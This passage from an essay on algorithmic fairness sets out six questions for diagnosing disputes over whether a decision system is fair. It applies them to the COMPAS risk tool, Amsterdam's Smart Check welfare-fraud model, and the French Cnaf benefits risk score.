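Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect the interests of decision-makers, such as profit. He would have researchers set the criteria aside and study how automated decisions affect people's welfare within and across groups. A board member who took this advice would want to know how another year in prison affects each prisoner and how each prisoner's release affects the neighbourhood they move to. The table contains neither, so the members could all know every fact in it and still lack the facts that this member considers most important.

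## How can a disagreement about fairness be diagnosed?

The parole board could find the source of its disagreement because everyone accepted the facts in Leben's table. In most disputes, the parties differ about several things at once and may not know which difference matters. They can find out by working through six questions in order. The order matters because two people can't usefully argue about why a gap exists if they measured it in different populations.

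People who disagree about whether a system is fair should first check that the gap between groups is real. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) warns that audits of small groups often flag differences that are mostly noise. Suppose a lender approves 12 of 20 applicants in one group and 9 of 20 in another. The rates differ by 15 percentage points. A gap at least that large would appear about four times in ten if both groups had the same underlying chance of approval.

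1. **Are the parties judging the same object?** It could be a score, a decision or what happens afterwards. If one side means the lender's scores and the other means its approvals, both can be right, since calibrated scores can lead to decisions with equal error rates.

2. **Are they judging the same people?** Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency. Overall, men and women had statistically indistinguishable results. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, women reached the shortlist at only 79% of the men's rate. Candidates aged 55 and over were missing from the data altogether, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Two auditors could reach opposite verdicts on this agency without either making a mistake.

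3. **Are they using the same label, and does it measure what they care about?** If one side checks a hospital's scores against cost and the other against illness, their findings don't contradict each other. If they share a label but only one trusts it, they need to find out how the records arose. Earlier decisions may have shaped them. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, describe a feedback loop in which police return to places with recorded crimes and so record more crimes there, even if the original records were random.

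4. **Do they agree on what caused the gap between the groups?** If not, each may have chosen the measure that suits their own explanation, as in Binns's table. Evidence could bring them together, for example on whether a lender's higher interest rates caused some of the defaults.

5. **Do they agree on which differences may count?** Two people can agree that low incomes explain the defaults and disagree about whether a lender may act on income. This is a moral disagreement, and more data about defaults won't settle it.

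6. **Would the dispute survive agreement on all of this?** If so, the parties either have different ideas of fairness or give fairness different weight against other aims. They can tell which by asking whether the losing side thinks the policy is fair, or thinks it is unfair but worth keeping. The UK benefits department, in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, considers gaps between groups alongside the size of the fraud problem and the safeguards for claimants. A critic could accept every measured gap and still object to how the department weighs them.

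### Changing one assumption at a time

People often can't say which of their assumptions matter. Instead of asking them, it is better to change one assumption, keep everything else the same, and see whether the verdict changes.

Suppose one person judges the lender by separation and another by independence. On the branch's records, the error rates are equal, so the first person calls the lender fair. The second calls it unfair because the approval rates differ. Now suppose the branch recorded 20 of B's repayers as defaulters, as in the earlier example. The lender has then approved only 67% of the repayers in B, so the first person also calls it unfair. The second still does, so the two now agree, although neither has changed their criterion. Their disagreement therefore depended on the accuracy of the records.

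If both people had kept their verdicts, the records would not have been the source of their disagreement, and they could move on to the next assumption. Someone who would keep the same verdict whatever the facts must have a reason for it that doesn't depend on the facts.

The test can miss assumptions that matter only in combination. For example, someone might change their verdict only if the records were biased and the bias came from discrimination rather than a computer fault. Changing either assumption alone would have no effect, so the most plausible combinations are worth testing too.

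A more serious limit is that some assumptions can't be checked. Nobody can observe how a person would have scored as a member of another group, or count crimes that left no record. The parties can still calculate the point at which the result would change. Under the test that Yeom and Tschantz proposed, the lender passes if at least 60% of the recorded gap in repayment is real. If the best evidence showed only that between 50% and 75% was real, the parties couldn't tell whether the lender passes. Their disagreement would still come from a factual assumption, but they would have to settle it like a moral disagreement, by deciding which mistake is worse and who should bear the risk.

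### What the COMPAS dispute turns on

ProPublica and Northpointe gave the same answers to the first three questions. Both evaluated the tool's forecasts, not judges' decisions about jail. Both studied defendants from Broward County and used new arrests as the label. Flores and colleagues objected to the cut-off, but moving it did not remove the gap in error rates. So the answers to these questions can't explain why ProPublica and Northpointe reached opposite verdicts.

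The assumption both sides share may be wrong, and the company's defence depends on it more than ProPublica's verdict does. The analysis by Fogliato and colleagues implies that if enough white defendants had reoffended undetected to make the true base rates equal, ProPublica's verdict would stand but the company's defence would fail, so the tool would be unfair by both criteria.

ProPublica's finding is much harder to overturn by changing the label. COMPAS gave higher-risk scores to about 800 black defendants who had no new arrest. The black false positive rate would fall to the white rate only if about 500 of those 800 had reoffended undetected and no white defendants had. Even then, the gap in false negative rates would widen, because the tool would have correctly flagged 500 more black reoffenders.

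Suppose instead that rearrest measures offending accurately. The base rates then really do differ, and the theorems apply. The verdicts remain opposed, so the next question is why the base rates differ. Two people who disagree about which differences may count could respond differently to learning that unemployment explained the whole gap. Someone who thinks a court may detain people for being dangerous, whatever made them so, would not change their mind. Someone who thinks a court should not hold unemployment against a defendant might, especially since the COMPAS questionnaire asks about employment.

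Hedden's coin example can test any disagreement that remains, because it involves no history, bad labels or disputed evidence. Someone who objects to COMPAS's error rates but not to the coin predictor's must be relying on something absent from the coin case, such as biased policing or poor evidence about black defendants. Someone who objects to both thinks that people with the same outcome are owed the same chance of error, and no discovery about Broward County would change that view.

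The published dispute was therefore mainly about which criterion to apply. Even under the company's own criterion, its defence depends on how well arrests measure crime.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A more recent dispute has unusually open records. In 2019, Amsterdam began developing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records or visit applicants' homes, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigate. The city released versions of the model to MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, and ran the journalists' tests on data it could not legally share.

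The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. It learned from 3,400 past investigations. The figures for the first version come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. "Wrongly flagged" means the application did not warrant investigation.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
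| Flagged, among all applicants (independence) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged (predictive parity) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants ("false positive share") | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, among those who did not warrant investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by three of these measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the other. The figures imply that 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants warranted investigation, so the pattern resembles the one in COMPAS.

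The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. It thought predictive parity focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. But innocent people in different groups can still face different risks of being flagged when this share is equal. With these base rates, if the model wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, it would flag 26% of the innocent Dutch applicants and 35% of the innocent non-Dutch ones.

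When the city tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants, the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. The team then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had warranted investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the reverse among the other cases. This almost eliminated the gap in false positive share, but the gap in predictive parity grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

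*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) reports a similar side effect. Across six types of model, reweighting raised the false negative rate by 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points in groups where the predicted event was more common. Whether this is a harm depends on the decision. A false negative denies a qualified job applicant an interview, but it spares a welfare applicant an investigation.

Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ. The theorems rule out meeting all the criteria at once, but not improving on several of them. Suppose the city had ignored the scores of non-Dutch applicants and flagged 26% of these applicants at random. The false positive rate would have been 26% in both groups, about 40% of flags would have been wrong in both, and the gap in overall flags would have more than halved. But the city would have missed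 74% of the non-Dutch applications that warranted investigation, compared with 56% of the Dutch ones.

### Why the city stopped

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model to test whether it would treat groups equally and choose cases better than caseworkers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes the MIT Technology Review article, reports that it did neither. The model flagged more people than before and was no better at finding applications that warranted investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

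Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and chance may have contributed. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 11% of 800 women and 9% of 800 men, a gap at least that large would appear nearly one time in five even if its true error rates for women and men were equal.

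In November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot, although some of the team had wanted another year of testing. A few months later he told a council meeting that a biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify. *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, still says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, but that claim describes the tests before the pilot.

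The six questions separate two disputes. The first was about whether the model was biased, and the third question matters most to it. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation. If investigators had been too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, the true gap in base rates was smaller than the recorded one, and reweighting partly corrected an error. If the labels were right, reweighting deliberately shifted investigations from one group to another. Equal false positive shares could occur in either case. To tell the two apart, the city could have had several investigators judge the same files with nationality hidden.

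The other dispute was with the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates. In March 2022 it told the city to stop because the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Suppose only the pilot's results had been different, showing that the model was accurate and treated every group equally. The project manager would have continued, since he had called the earlier results fair and a reason to proceed. The Council's stated objections would still have applied, so its dispute with the city didn't depend on which fairness measure the city chose.

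### A French case from 2026

France's national family benefits agency, Cnaf, uses a risk score to choose which recipients to check for wrong payments. Digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and other organisations are challenging the score before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) says that an internal Cnaf study from 2025 recognised discriminatory effects.

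In a later court filing, La Quadrature du Net (2026) pointed out that Cnaf had put a new version of the disputed model into use that January. Evidence about one version doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

The two sides also rely on different facts. Cnaf (2025) told its ethics committee that both versions leave out sensitive variables such as gender and nationality, which supports the claim that there is no direct discrimination. The plaintiffs object to the model's effects, and a model can have unequal effects without using those variables. Both sides may therefore be right about the facts, in which case the court would still have to decide what the law requires.

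They could also disagree about the label. The model looks for overpayments, not for money owed to recipients. Cnaf chose this because, it says, recipients or local offices eventually correct 90% of underpayments but only 40% of overpayments. If there were 100 errors of each kind, 60 overpayments and 10 underpayments would remain uncorrected. This supports Cnaf's choice if the aim is to find uncorrected errors, but someone who mainly wants poor families to get what they are owed would care more about the 10 underpayments.

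Random checks would avoid most of this. A Cnaf working group noted that the Council of Europe has urged agencies since 2017 to abandon targeting models. Cnaf (2025) took this to mean that agencies should favour random selection, or at least justify any targeting very rigorously. Random checks would select the same share of every group, and the same share of the innocent people in each group, but more of the checks would probably find nothing.

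### Should the policy itself be part of the diagnosis?

Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that choosing among formal criteria is the wrong way to pursue justice. In his view, most work on algorithmic fairness examines only the moment of decision, such as when a judge reads a risk score. It treats as fixed both the social conditions that produced the groups' different base rates and the consequences of a bad score. Reformers can then only choose one criterion or balance several, and either way the unjust institution stays in place.

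Green also proposes reforms that reduce the inequalities that exist before the decision, and reforms that reduce the harm to people who receive an unfavourable one. The racial gap in COMPAS's false positive rates matters a great deal if a high-risk score leads to jail, but does little harm if the score leads to a reminder of the court date and a free bus ticket.

Green calls this an escape from the impossibility of fairness. The theorems still hold, but the first reform could eventually make the base rates equal, and the second makes it less important if a tool violates one of the criteria.

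A defender of diagnosis can reply that the answers show where to intervene. If the labels are wrong, better records may help. If the lender's interest rates cause the defaults, the lender should look at its rates, because changing the approval rule leaves the cause in place. If the main harm comes from needless home visits, the city can restrict them.

This reply is weaker when critics doubt that anybody has to make the decision, because a procedure that begins with the tool's scores may reach their objection last. Amsterdam first presented its plan to the Participation Council in 2021, two years after work on the model had begun. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Questions about error rates would not have led to that suggestion. Hilde Weerts, in Cursor's *Fairness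 methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, likewise suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place. Anyone using the six questions should therefore start by asking what the policy is for and whether it needs to single people out.

Social reform can take decades, and courts and welfare offices have to make decisions in the meantime. When Amsterdam gave up its Smart Check model, it went back to caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said that stopping was "a bit like no decision", because many of the objections to the model also applied to the caseworkers.
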